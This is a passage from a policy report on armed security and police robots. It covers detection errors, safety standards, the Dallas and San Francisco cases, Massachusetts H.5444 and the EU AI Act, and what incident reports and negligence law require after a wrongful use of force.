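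A detector can mistake a phone for a knife even when its camera and computer work and its software runs as trained. A second copy of the detector wouldn't catch the error, because it would make the same mistake with the same image. The error rate also depends on the surroundings. A detector that makes one mistake a month outside a hotel could make fifty in an evening if the hotel holds a Halloween party with plastic knives.

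The ISO draft addresses what sensors can detect by referring to IEC/TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. But a sensor that stops a robot in front of a pram only needs to detect that something is there, and the robot can stop even if the reading is uncertain. Deciding whether to spray someone is harder when the client may be about to be stabbed, because holding back could also lead to injury.

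Performance levels would still be useful for the parts that control the weapon. A standard could require level d or e for the valve that closes when it loses power, the button that disables the spray, and the circuit that keeps the weapon off until an approval arrives. These requirements would prevent a robot from spraying a crowd because of a loose wire, but they would not stop it from spraying a man with a phone if the operator had mistakenly approved force against him.

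### How the car industry treats such errors

A self-driving car can also run someone over when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when a vehicle's sensors or software work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse them in foreseeable ways.

Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian or a picture of a person on the back of a bus. They sort the situations a car may meet by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups. For known hazards, they improve the sensors or restrict where the car may drive. To find unknown ones, they test the car in many different conditions until the remaining risk seems acceptable.

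This would suit a guard robot quite well. The angle of Taki Allen's hand outside Kenwood High School would be a triggering condition, and the alert would make it a known one. The manufacturer could then retrain the software on similar pictures or disable the weapon at dusk.

To show with about 95% confidence that a robot and its operator wrongly spray someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs 30,000 hours of testing without an error. This follows from the rule of three, which also applies to injuries. A hundred robots with disconnected weapons could complete those hours in two weeks, but the result would apply only to places like the ones they patrolled.

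UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, in which the manufacturer states explicitly why its product is safe enough and supports each claim with arguments and evidence. Independent assessors then look for flaws, and the manufacturer must keep checking the product's safety after it goes on sale. The standard doesn't set a maximum number of accidents. It is mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so a company whose robot depends on an operator's approval to be safe would need to add evidence about the operator, such as how many false alarms planted as tests she approves.

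Neither standard transfers perfectly to guard robots. Everyone agrees that a car shouldn't hit a pedestrian, but people may disagree about whether a guard robot should have sprayed a drunk who was waving a bottle, so the testers would need lawyers to decide which uses of force count as errors. Attackers also adapt to the robot, unlike hazards such as low sun. Once thieves know that a robot ignores phones, for example, somebody will hide a blade in a phone case.

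### What a standard for armed robots would need

A committee that wanted to write one could borrow a lot. The table goes through the six steps in a use of force:

| Step | What existing standards offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a threat | ISO 21448's search for triggering conditions | A maximum rate of wrongly flagged people, with separate results for children and for different skin colours |
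| Choosing a response | The draft ISO 13482's clause on autonomous decisions | A rule that milder responses come first |
| Human approval | The draft's rules for controls and displays | A maximum share of planted false alarms that operators may approve in the time a real incident allows |
| Remote control | Requirements for stopping and for loss of power | A maximum age for the video behind a command to fire |
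| Physical effect | Contact limits for healthy adults | One limit for the target and a much lower one for everyone else |
| Record | The Machinery Regulation's one-year rule | A record of what the operator saw when she approved the force |

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems. It treats bystanders and accident investigators as separate groups with different needs. A bystander mainly needs to know that the robot is armed and who controls it, while an investigator needs the logs.

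The standard would have to use each country's law, not its own definition, to establish who is a lawful target. It would also have to include tests of whether the robot and its operator stay within that law.

No international standard for robots that use force on people seems to exist, and there is no sign that ISO, UL or IEEE is drafting one. Police forces may have their own purchasing rules. The closest standard is ISO/WD 25874, an early draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which reached its current stage in April 2026. The draft excludes military and airborne robots but doesn't mention police robots, so some general requirements could apply to police robots on the ground unless the committee later adds the usual exclusion. Those requirements still wouldn't specify how accurate a robot with pepper spray has to be.

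There is a decent argument against writing a standard for armed robots. Green thinks human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, and a certificate could do the same for armed robots before anyone has shown that they are. Franklin points out that standards aren't law, but that companies end up following them when customers or regulators ask for certification. Without a standard, a cautious shopping centre has one more reason not to buy the spray.

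This works only on cautious buyers. Mithril Defense's drones are already at Deltona High School, and no standard limits how often their pilots can hit the wrong student. Committees are understandably reluctant to set a limit, because they would have to state how many such errors are acceptable.

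## Police rules and laws on who may authorise force by a robot

Very few police rules and laws specify who may order a robot to use force on someone, and safety standards don't either. Most police rules and laws on these robots either ban a weapon or require the police to report on it.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas, then retreated into a college building. Police negotiated with him for about two hours, during which he claimed to have planted bombs. The SWAT team then proposed fixing about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. Police chief David Brown approved the plan, and officers drove the robot close to Johnson and set off the charge, killing him. Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot, according to Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco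 police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*.

Brown said that his officers worked out the plan in about 20 minutes and that he told them not to bring the building down. Neither Texas law nor department policy seems to have covered the use of robots as weapons, so he had only the ordinary rules on deadly force to guide him.

In January 2018 a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, declined to charge the officers over the killing. Its decision left open whether police should have the option of killing with a robot and who should control that option.

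### San Francisco, November and December 2022

A California law, AB 481, requires police forces to get approval for a written policy on military-style equipment, which includes remotely controlled robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the city's draft policy that forbade using robots for force against any person. The police crossed it out. Their version allowed a robot to kill when somebody's life was in imminent danger and no other kind of force would be enough.

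The draft also listed the situations in which police could use robots at all, including arrests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the policy because equipment that police reserve for extreme cases tends to end up in everyday use.

On 29 November 2022 the Board approved the policy by eight votes to three. The policy reserved the decision for the chief of police, the assistant chief of operations and the deputy chief of special operations. The police had no robots with lethal weapons and no plans to give one a gun, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). They wanted to be able to use a robot with an explosive charge to break into a building where someone was violent or armed, and to incapacitate or disorient that person.

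Few rules name the people who may authorise force by a robot. One that did required a deputy chief's approval, which had two advantages. If an explosive carried by the robot killed a hostage, everyone would know who had approved its use. Having to call a deputy chief would also discourage officers from using the robot for routine arrests.

However, a senior officer may be miles away and know only what officers at the scene tell her. If they wrongly report that the flat next door is empty, she may approve force that injures the family inside. The rule also works only when there is time to reach her. In Dallas the chief had hours, but a man running at a client outside a hotel would arrive before anyone could contact the deputy chief.

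The police also classified the explosive charge as an "intermediate" use of force, or one level higher if it seriously injured or killed somebody. This classification depends partly on the outcome, but the officer who approves an explosion needs to know beforehand how serious it is.

A week later, after protests, the Board reversed its decision. It explicitly banned the police from using robots to kill, according to the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, and sent the question back to a committee. The Board doesn't seem to have lifted the ban since.

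The ban is narrower than Peskin's original sentence because it covers only deadly force. In June 2026 EFF warned other cities against simply copying it. EFF wants rules that cover both robots and drones and forbid pepper spray, Tasers, rubber bullets and ramming as well as deadly force. It also wants the rules to stop cities from buying armed machines.

In 2025 the San Francisco police had 17 ground robots. Outside training they deployed only Throwbots, small robots that officers can throw into a building to look around. The department reported that it used these seven times and found no injuries or breaches of the policy.

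### What California's AB 481 requires

AB 481 became law in September 2021. It covers police, sheriffs, district attorneys and probation departments, as Legalfina's *Section § 7070* explains. Before one of these agencies buys military-style equipment or uses it in a new way, it must publish a draft policy, wait at least 30 days, hold a public hearing and get the approval of its elected governing body. The agency must then report every year on each type of equipment, and the governing body must review the policy, according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*.

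The governing body may approve equipment only if no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. San Francisco's Board can refuse to renew the policy or demand changes if the police haven't met the law's standards, according to the Police Department's *2025 Annual Report*, which the Board approved in 2026.

State agencies face fewer requirements, which would matter if the California Highway Patrol, for example, wanted an armed robot. State agencies must write a policy, but they don't need a governing body's approval or an annual report, according to the California Attorney General's *Guidance re* (2024).

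Under these rules, elected politicians approve which machines the police may have and what they may do with them, months before anyone knows whom a machine will be used against. AB 481 doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. Local governments can add their own requirements, according to the City of Santa Clara's *AB-481 Law enforcement and state agencies*, and San Francisco's three-officer clause was one attempt to require such approval.

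The law's main achievement has been to bring police plans to public attention. San Francisco's police had to disclose their plan for deadly robots, which led the city's supervisors to hold hearings and then reject it, according to the local news site 48 Hills (2024). Public hearings on police drones in October 2026 also drew angry crowds, although residents mostly worried about warrantless searches and stored footage, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

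Oakland's police department also discussed loading a robot with live shotgun rounds, while working on its AB 481 policy in 2022. The robot already carried a disrupter, which bomb squads use to break up a bomb before it explodes, and this one could also fire ordinary shotgun shells. After journalists reported the discussions, the department said it had decided against the idea. That decision is weaker than San Francisco's ban because the department could reverse it, but under AB 481 it would need the city council's approval first.

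### Massachusetts: a ban that never mentions a human decision

The strictest American proposal is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' House Bill 5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). Under the bill, it would be a crime for anyone to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate an armed robot. A first offence would mean at least 18 months in custody, without probation or parole during that time, and a fourth could mean up to 15 years.

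The bill defines a robot broadly, as a device that can move and works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, whether it follows a person's commands, its own sensors or both. A weapon is anything "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury", including chemical irritants and projectiles. Pepper spray counts, and a net launcher probably does too.

Armed security robots would therefore be illegal in Massachusetts, even if a human carefully approved each spray. A security company would be committing a crime just by putting one outside a hotel.

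#### Restraint

A separate clause makes it a crime to knowingly use a robot to physically restrain someone or try to restrain them. It also covers using a robot to criminally harass someone or threaten to commit a crime. The penalty for a first offence is up to two and a half years in custody, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

This clause applies to officials as well as private citizens, and the exceptions for police don't seem to cover it. The officers in Lubbock, Texas, who fired tear gas from a robot and then rolled the robot onto a suspect would have broken the bill's rules twice. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, police used an unarmed Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage. It is unclear whether cornering him was an attempt at physical restraint, which the bill doesn't define.

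It would also produce strange results for an unarmed humanoid bodyguard. If the robot grabbed the running man's wrist, anyone who knowingly used it to do so would commit a crime. If it kicked him in the chest, neither the weapon clause nor the restraint clause would clearly apply, although the ordinary law of assault would. A human guard could lawfully do either if it was reasonable in defence of the client.

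The weapon clause also does not cover harm caused by a robot's weight. A patrol robot that runs into a pram has no weapon, and nobody has knowingly used it to restrain anyone, so the family would have to rely on other laws.

#### Exceptions for the police

Police could still use armed robots to destroy or defuse explosives. They could also use the robots "for the destruction of property" when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related training and testing. These exceptions wouldn't have allowed the Dallas bombing, because the target was a man.

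An explosive charge on a door can kill whoever is behind it. San Francisco's police described their plan partly as a way to break into a building, and a police force in Massachusetts could describe a similar charge as a way to destroy a door. A court would probably reject that excuse if the officers had really been aiming at someone behind the door. The case would be harder if they only wanted the door open and didn't know that a child was hiding there. The ordinary law on police force would still apply, but the bill doesn't require officers to check who is behind the door.

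The bill also does not require a human to decide when the weapon fires. A police robot that found a suspected bomb and fired its disrupter by itself would fit the exception as well as one that waited for an officer. The bill does require approval for other decisions. The attorney general can grant waivers to companies, for instance for research into stopping people from arming robots, and police need a judge's warrant to send an armed robot onto private property if an officer would need one to enter.

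The bill would require the secretary of public safety to write regulations on how police may use armed robots. Those regulations could require an officer to approve each shot, and would be the easiest place to add that rule. The bill already requires police to report each use.

The attacks lawmakers had in mind help explain why the bill does not address human approval. Michael Day, who argued for the bill in the House, cited a Tennessee man who had prepared to bomb an electricity substation with a drone and a teenager in Arizona who had planned to attack a pride parade, according to the Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill*. A human was in control in both plots, so a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped either one.

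#### What happened to the bill

The Massachusetts House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. Statehouse reporter Colin Young said in NEPM's *Massachusetts lawmakers serve up immigrant shields, killer bots & $63B 'eggless omelets'* (2026) that he expected it to "mostly sail right through" the Senate, which had backed a similar idea a couple of years earlier. Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union both helped to shape the bill.

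The bill went to the Senate's budget committee the next day. The formal session ended on 31 July without a vote on it, and the committee still hadn't acted by early September, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). A related Senate bill was in the same committee.

The law firm Mintz, in *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, had suggested putting the ban into a large economic development bill instead. The Senate passed its version of that bill in July with new rules on AI, and a committee of both chambers then had to work out a compromise, according to the Revere Journal's *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the compromise will include the robot ban. Negotiators dropped the Senate's earlier attempt, which was also part of an economic development bill.

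Massachusetts lawmakers can still pass bills in informal sessions, but a single objection can block one. Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the last full week of November, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026). H.5444 doesn't seem to have become law. If it hasn't passed when the new legislature meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

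### Other American laws and bills

A few laws limit armed drones, but almost none protect Americans from police use of armed ground robots. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), published by EFF, slightly overstates this by saying that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones and robots.

California came closest to changing that. Its legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a ban similar to the Massachusetts one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Governing, he argued that police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". A later bill, SB 93, also failed.

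Newsom has a point. If a man with a rifle has barricaded himself in a motel room, a robot that puts tear gas through the window may be safer for everyone than officers who go in with guns. A complete ban would leave police to choose between waiting and going in. But a siege also gives a human the most time to approve force, so an exception for sieges could require a senior officer's approval and a check of the neighbouring rooms, whereas his veto left police with neither requirement.

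The Policing Project has considered whether regulating armed robots would be better than banning them. Without regulation, little stops police from using armed robots now, but opponents of the robots fear that regulation would give police permission to use them. The group still prefers a moratorium, partly because police lack effective oversight and are often shielded from liability when they do wrong. The same problems would weaken a rule requiring human approval, because the rule has little effect if nobody punishes an officer who approves force carelessly.

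Proposals in other states differ on whom to restrict. A New York bill would ban civilians from arming robots, while a Montana proposal would have restricted the police as well, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Under the New York bill, a hotel could not buy a robot with pepper spray, but the police could still buy the same model.

North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but lawmakers narrowed it after lobbying by a police association, which left police free to fit a Taser or pepper spray. Tasers sometimes kill people, so banning only "lethal" weapons does not rule out deaths.

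A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a fine of up to $25,000. A dangerous weapon is one that can readily cause death or serious injury. This includes guns, but a company whose drones carry pepper gel could argue that the gel doesn't qualify. The FAA also doesn't generally regulate flights inside buildings. The law therefore probably does little to restrict the drones at Deltona High School.

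### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the person in charge in more detail than any of these American laws. Under Article 14, makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

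None of this requires a human to approve each use of force. A robot that counts down before using force and has a working stop button could arguably comply, if the overseer had a realistic chance to press it. Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. Ben Green's objection to human oversight policies applies here, because Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to catch errors but sets no minimum for how many she must catch.

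It is also unclear how much of a guard robot's software counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recognising people at a distance by their faces, and may also cover inferring someone's intentions from their body or behaviour. Software that only looks for knives isn't on the list, although a mistake could lead the robot to spray an innocent person.

The strictest clause requires at least two competent people to each verify a face recognition match before anyone acts on it. If a robot outside a hotel in Paris matched a running man to a list of known thieves, two guards would have to check the match before the hotel acted on it. European privacy law would probably forbid the hotel to run such a system, however.

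EU or national law can exempt the police from this double check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Private guards get no such exemption, so they could face a stricter rule than the police.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

### Military rules and the UN talks

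The US military has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department chose this wording to allow weapons that choose their own targets after someone has switched them on.

The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons twice, before development and again before soldiers get them, but it doesn't require approval for each shot. San Francisco's dropped clause put three officers in charge of each use but required no special test of the robot. A sensible rule for police could require both testing and approval of each use, since a chief who is called for approval can't judge from the call how often the robot's camera mistakes phones for guns.

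The directive applies to the Defense Department but not to a city's police or a hotel's guards, even if they buy the same robot.

Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and met again in November 2026. That convention covers war, including civil war, but not riots or isolated acts of violence. So a new agreement under it wouldn't automatically govern a police robot at a demonstration or a private security robot outside a hotel.

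The UN General Assembly can consider a wider range of issues, and its 2025 consultations also covered human rights. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war. Until countries agree on one, the UN's general principles on police force apply to robots as they do to batons, but they don't specify who must authorise a robot's use of force.

### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They also promised to review how customers planned to use the robots, where possible.

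The pledge makes it harder for a police force to arm a robot, because the force would have to do it without the maker's help. But the pledge has no penalties, and it can't stop buyers from attaching weapons themselves. Mintz notes that people in the United States are selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

Unitree's humanoid bodyguard has no weapon of its own in the company's video, so it arguably follows the wording of the pledge. However, a robot that heavy can hurt somebody without a weapon.

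Companies can also change their policies on arming robots. Skydio supplies drones to many American police forces, and outsiders had understood that it wouldn't let the military arm them. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong and called such bans by companies "ultimately misguided", according to EFF. He was talking about military use, but EFF fears that armed police drones will follow. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, has lobbied for laws like H.5444, which would hold its competitors to the same promise. Such a law would protect children as well as the company's business, since one video of an armed robot dog hurting a child could put customers off all robot dogs.

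### Which rules bind private guards

The table shows what each rule controls:

| Rule | Status | What it controls | Binds private guards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's first policy | Dropped after a week in 2022 | Decision-maker: three senior officers | No |
| San Francisco's ban | Since December 2022 | Weapon: no deadly force by police robots | No |
| California AB 481 | In force | Reporting, and approval of equipment in advance | No |
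| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed only by the House | Weapon and reporting, and bans restraint | Yes |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed in 2024 | Weapon | Yes |
| New York bill on civilians | Proposed | Weapon | Yes |
| North Dakota's drone law | In force | Weapon: no lethal weapons on police drones | No |
| US ban on armed drones | In force | Weapon | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 at the earliest | Decision-maker: human oversight of high-risk AI | Yes, if they use a listed system |
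| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version | Decision-maker: human judgement and senior review | No |
| Robot makers' pledge | Voluntary | Weapon | No, only the companies that signed |

The rules that would apply to private guards mostly ban weapons on robots. A ban is easier to enforce than a rule about who approves force, because an inspector can see a canister of pepper spray on a robot but can't see whether its operator usually looks at the picture before she approves. A ban also protects bystanders from an operator's mistakes, which an approval rule can't do. The drawback is that the robot can't spray a real attacker either.

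Where no such ban applies, as in most of the United States, a hotel that buys a ground robot with pepper spray can largely decide who may approve spraying, or whether anyone has to. Assault and self-defence law still applies, so a person the robot wrongly sprayed could sue. But the hotel wouldn't need to show anyone beforehand that a human would approve the spray, and it could change its procedure at any time.

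## What incident reports record, and who is held responsible

People can sue if a robot wrongly sprays them, but first they have to find out what happened. Nobody has publicly established what happened even in the best-known case of a security robot injuring someone, which involved no weapon and took a few seconds.

### The K5 at Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, at about 2.39 pm, a K5 on patrol at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy.

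Tiffany Teng said that the robot knocked her son face down and then rolled over his right foot, according to The Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016). She screamed and pushed against the robot but couldn't stop it, and her husband had to pull the boy away. An ambulance crew found no serious injury but advised the family to see a doctor.

Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in what it called a field incident report. It said the robot veered left to avoid the boy, but he "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine". The robot stopped, the boy fell, and the robot resumed its patrol once his parents had picked him up. The company apologised for a "freakish accident" that left him with a scraped leg and a slightly swollen bruise.

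The two accounts of the first contact may differ less than they seem to. Teng also said she saw her son bump into the robot, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*. The robot's next action matters more, because toddlers often bump into things and a security robot should stop when one bumps into it.

Knightscope's evidence that the robot did stop was that its sensors registered no vibration and its motors registered no fault. Stacy Stephens of Knightscope told KTVU that both would have registered if the robot had run over something. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) interpreted the same readings as a failure of the sensors to register an obstacle correctly. How strongly the readings support Knightscope depends on how reliably the sensors detect a toddler's foot. The lack of an alert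 is good evidence if they detect it nine times out of ten, but very weak evidence if they detect it one time in ten.

An investigator could have measured this by driving a K5 over a dummy foot. Someone independent of Knightscope and the shopping centre would have needed the full sensor logs, the robot's video and footage from any other cameras nearby to settle the rest. Knightscope described its logs and video but doesn't seem to have released either. Teng said the robot's cameras might not have captured everything. The swollen foot makes her account somewhat more likely, although a toddler can also hurt a foot in a fall.

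The shopping centre took its K5s off patrol and promised a thorough investigation, but it does not appear to have published any findings. Archer News quoted Teng as saying, "All I want is an answer why this robot didn't stop." Knightscope upgraded the robot within a month, according to Mountain View Voice's *Knightscope upgrades tot-injuring bot* (2016).

### What one injury says about the rate

Knightscope said that its K5s had operated for over 35,000 hours and driven over 25,000 miles without any reported incidents. A full-time guard works about 2,000 hours a year, so one guard would take roughly 17 years to work that many hours.

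One injury in 35,000 hours is too little data to estimate the injury rate precisely. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one injury in about 6,300 hours to one in 1.4 million hours. The count is also in doubt, because a security guard told Teng that a robot had hit another child that week, while Knightscope said it knew of no similar incident. If the guard was right, the best estimate doubles to one injury in 17,500 hours.

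Hours are also a poor measure of exposure, because a K5 that spends the night in an empty car park adds eight hours to the total without coming near anyone.

Knightscope claims more than 3 million hours of autonomous operation. At one injury per 35,000 hours, its machines would have hurt about 86 people, but the press has reported far fewer. The true rate is therefore probably lower, although minor injuries such as bruised shins rarely make the news.

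### Who has to report an injury

Reporting to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, is voluntary and open to anyone. Its entry on the K5 collision, *Incident 51*, links to 27 reports. One is a statement from Knightscope and nearly all the others are press articles, so most of what they contain comes from the mother or the company. The entry gives the date as 12 July in one place and 7 July in another, and one of the 27 reports is mainly about a different K5 that an animal charity stopped using in 2017.

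The AI Incident Database records things that official reports often leave out. It rates the K5's autonomy as high, which means no human was involved in carrying out the action. Its classification scheme has a field for near misses. The database also includes failures to help, such as a 2019 incident in Huntington Park, California, in which a K5 didn't respond when an onlooker pressed its emergency button because of a fight.

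The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor with summaries written by AI. One summary, *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), attributes the injury to an "AI malfunction" and says the robot failed to detect the child. But a robot following a fixed dance routine may have no software for detecting children, in which case its failure to detect the child was not a malfunction.

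#### Police and workplaces

Police departments usually require officers to report their use of force, though the rules vary locally. The FBI also collects use-of-force data nationally, but agencies take part voluntarily. In 2025, 12,035 of the country's 19,277 law enforcement agencies submitted data, according to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*. Those that took part employ 78% of officers.

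The FBI's National Use-of-Force Data Collection covers incidents in which police force kills or seriously injures someone, or an officer fires a gun at or towards a person, according to HSToday's *FBI Releases 2019 Participation Data for the National Use-of-Force Data Collection*. A seriously injured bystander should count, but one who coughs for an hour after a robot sprays her wouldn't. Taki Allen's case wouldn't count either, because the officers outside Kenwood High School pointed their guns at him without firing. The collection has no obvious place to record that a robot delivered the force, so another killing by robot like the one in Dallas might appear only as a death by explosive.

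Agencies with no qualifying incidents in a month submit a "zero report", which is useful because it distinguishes them from agencies that didn't report.

Private guards have no national equivalent. American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when an employee is killed, admitted to hospital as an inpatient, or loses a limb or an eye in a work accident. A hotel would have to report it if a robot crushed a porter's hand badly enough to meet that threshold, but not if it did the same to a guest. Britain's rules also cover members of the public whom an ambulance takes from the scene to hospital for treatment, though they wouldn't have covered the boy in Palo Alto if his parents took him home.

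#### Products and vehicles

Companies that make, import or sell consumer products in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about defects that could create a substantial risk of injury. This duty applies even if no one has been hurt, so a company can have to report a defect revealed by a near miss. A humanoid bodyguard sold to the public for home use would probably be a consumer product, but a patrol robot that a company rents only to shopping centres probably wouldn't be.

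The closest thing to a good model for incident reporting comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It requires companies named in its order to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash (NHTSA). They must file within five days of learning of a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a vehicle striking a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian (NHTSA). Such a strike counts whether or not the pedestrian is hurt, which avoids disputes about how serious an injury must be.

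This order applies only to motor vehicles and does not require reports of near misses. If it covered security robots, Knightscope would have had to report the collision in Palo Alto whether or not the robot ran over the boy's foot. According to a 2026 notice, NHTSA has also moved to drop monthly reports from companies that have no crashes. Without these reports, which work like the FBI's zero reports, it would be harder to tell a company that had no crashes from one that failed to report them.

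#### Europe's serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If face recognition wrongly matched a man to a list of thieves and guards locked him in an office for hours, that might count even if he wasn't hurt, but a near miss wouldn't.

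The reports are meant to warn authorities early and hold providers accountable, according to Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules*. The Commission expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the high-risk rules it depends on.

| Channel | Who must report | What triggers a report | Near misses | Robot's role and bystanders |
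|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Harm or near harm involving AI | Yes | Records both |
| FBI collection | Nobody, but police may volunteer | Death, serious injury or a shot at someone | Only shots that miss | Serious injuries to bystanders, but no obvious place for robots |
| OSHA | Employers | Death or severe injury of an employee | No | Robot can appear in the description, but no bystanders |
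| CPSC | Makers, importers and sellers | A dangerous defect | If they reveal a defect | Both, for consumer products |
| NHTSA order | Companies it names | Listed crashes, including any strike of a pedestrian | No | Both, for motor vehicles |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | A serious incident | No | Both, for high-risk systems |

If an American hotel's robot sprayed the man returning the client's phone and he recovered within an hour, the hotel probably wouldn't have to report the incident to any of these.

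### The reports Massachusetts proposed

H.5444, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' bill against armed robots, would require each police agency to document, every quarter, every use of a robot with a weapon or a disrupter. The state would publish the information once a year.

Each report would give the date and time, the scope, target and objective of the use, whether the robot had a weapon, which permitted reason applied, and whether the police had a warrant. A complete entry might read: "At 21.40 on 10 May, police used an armed robot to open the door of flat 6 with one explosive charge. The permitted reason was an imminent threat to life. Police did not have a warrant."

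The bill doesn't require the police to report injuries, so they could file the same entry even if the explosion had deafened a child behind the door. Nor does it require them to report who approved the use, what that person could see, or whether the officer or the software controlled the robot. It also leaves out unarmed robots, so a police force that used Spot to corner somebody wouldn't have to report it.

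People could also sue for harm that results from a violation of the bill or its regulations, and anyone who won would recover their legal fees, which makes it more practical to sue over a minor injury. The child's family couldn't sue on this basis if the police lawfully blew the door open, but they could if the regulations required officers to check behind the door first and nobody did.

### What a useful report would contain

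Here is what an operator's company might file after its robot sprayed the man with the phone:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, place, robot and software version | 21.14, hotel entrance, robot 3, version 8.2 |
| Who or what controlled each step | Software drove and aimed, operator fired |
| What the software reported | "Knife, 0.90" |
| What the operator saw, and for how long | One still picture, 2.8 seconds |
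| Who approved the force, and why | Operator's name, "I can see a blade" |
| Force used | One burst of pepper spray |
| What the target was actually doing | Returning the client's phone |
| Everyone hurt or exposed | The man (eyes), baby in a pram (coughing) |
| Help given | Water after six minutes, then an ambulance |
| Evidence kept | Logs, and video from 30 seconds before the alarm |

The list of injured people in an incident report should include those the robot never touched. In Estonia, a delivery robot drove into traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026). A woman in Macau went to hospital after a humanoid robot startled her, though she had no physical injury.

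Her case also shows why incident reports need a separate field for how the robot was controlled. The education centre that used the robot said it was running on both programmed instructions and remote supervision, according to The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’*. That doesn't establish whether a person or the program stopped the robot right behind her.

Companies should report near misses too, on a shorter form. If an operator approves spray and cancels half a second later because she sees that the person is holding a phone, nobody gets hurt, but the manufacturer should still find out. Companies should also report each quarter how many hours their robots patrolled, how many alarms they raised and how many the operators approved, even if nothing went wrong. Without those totals, nobody can calculate an injury rate.

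Detailed reports take time, and companies may write them with a lawsuit in mind. The public version can leave out names, but an investigator needs to know who approved the force.

### Negligence and defective products

Several people or organizations may be legally responsible for the same wrongful spraying, and the victim can often sue all of them. The students at Kenwood sued their school system, the police and Omnilert together.

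To win a negligence claim, the man with the phone would have to show that somebody owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his injury. An operator who approved the spray without looking at the picture was probably negligent. Her employer is usually liable for her mistakes at work, and may have been negligent itself, for instance by giving her forty robots to watch.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

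B < P × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose a second camera costs $1,000 a year and would prevent one wrongful spraying every ten years, with average harm of $30,000. The camera would prevent an expected $3,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs, so the hotel should buy it. Without incident reports, though, the man's lawyer would struggle to prove *P*.

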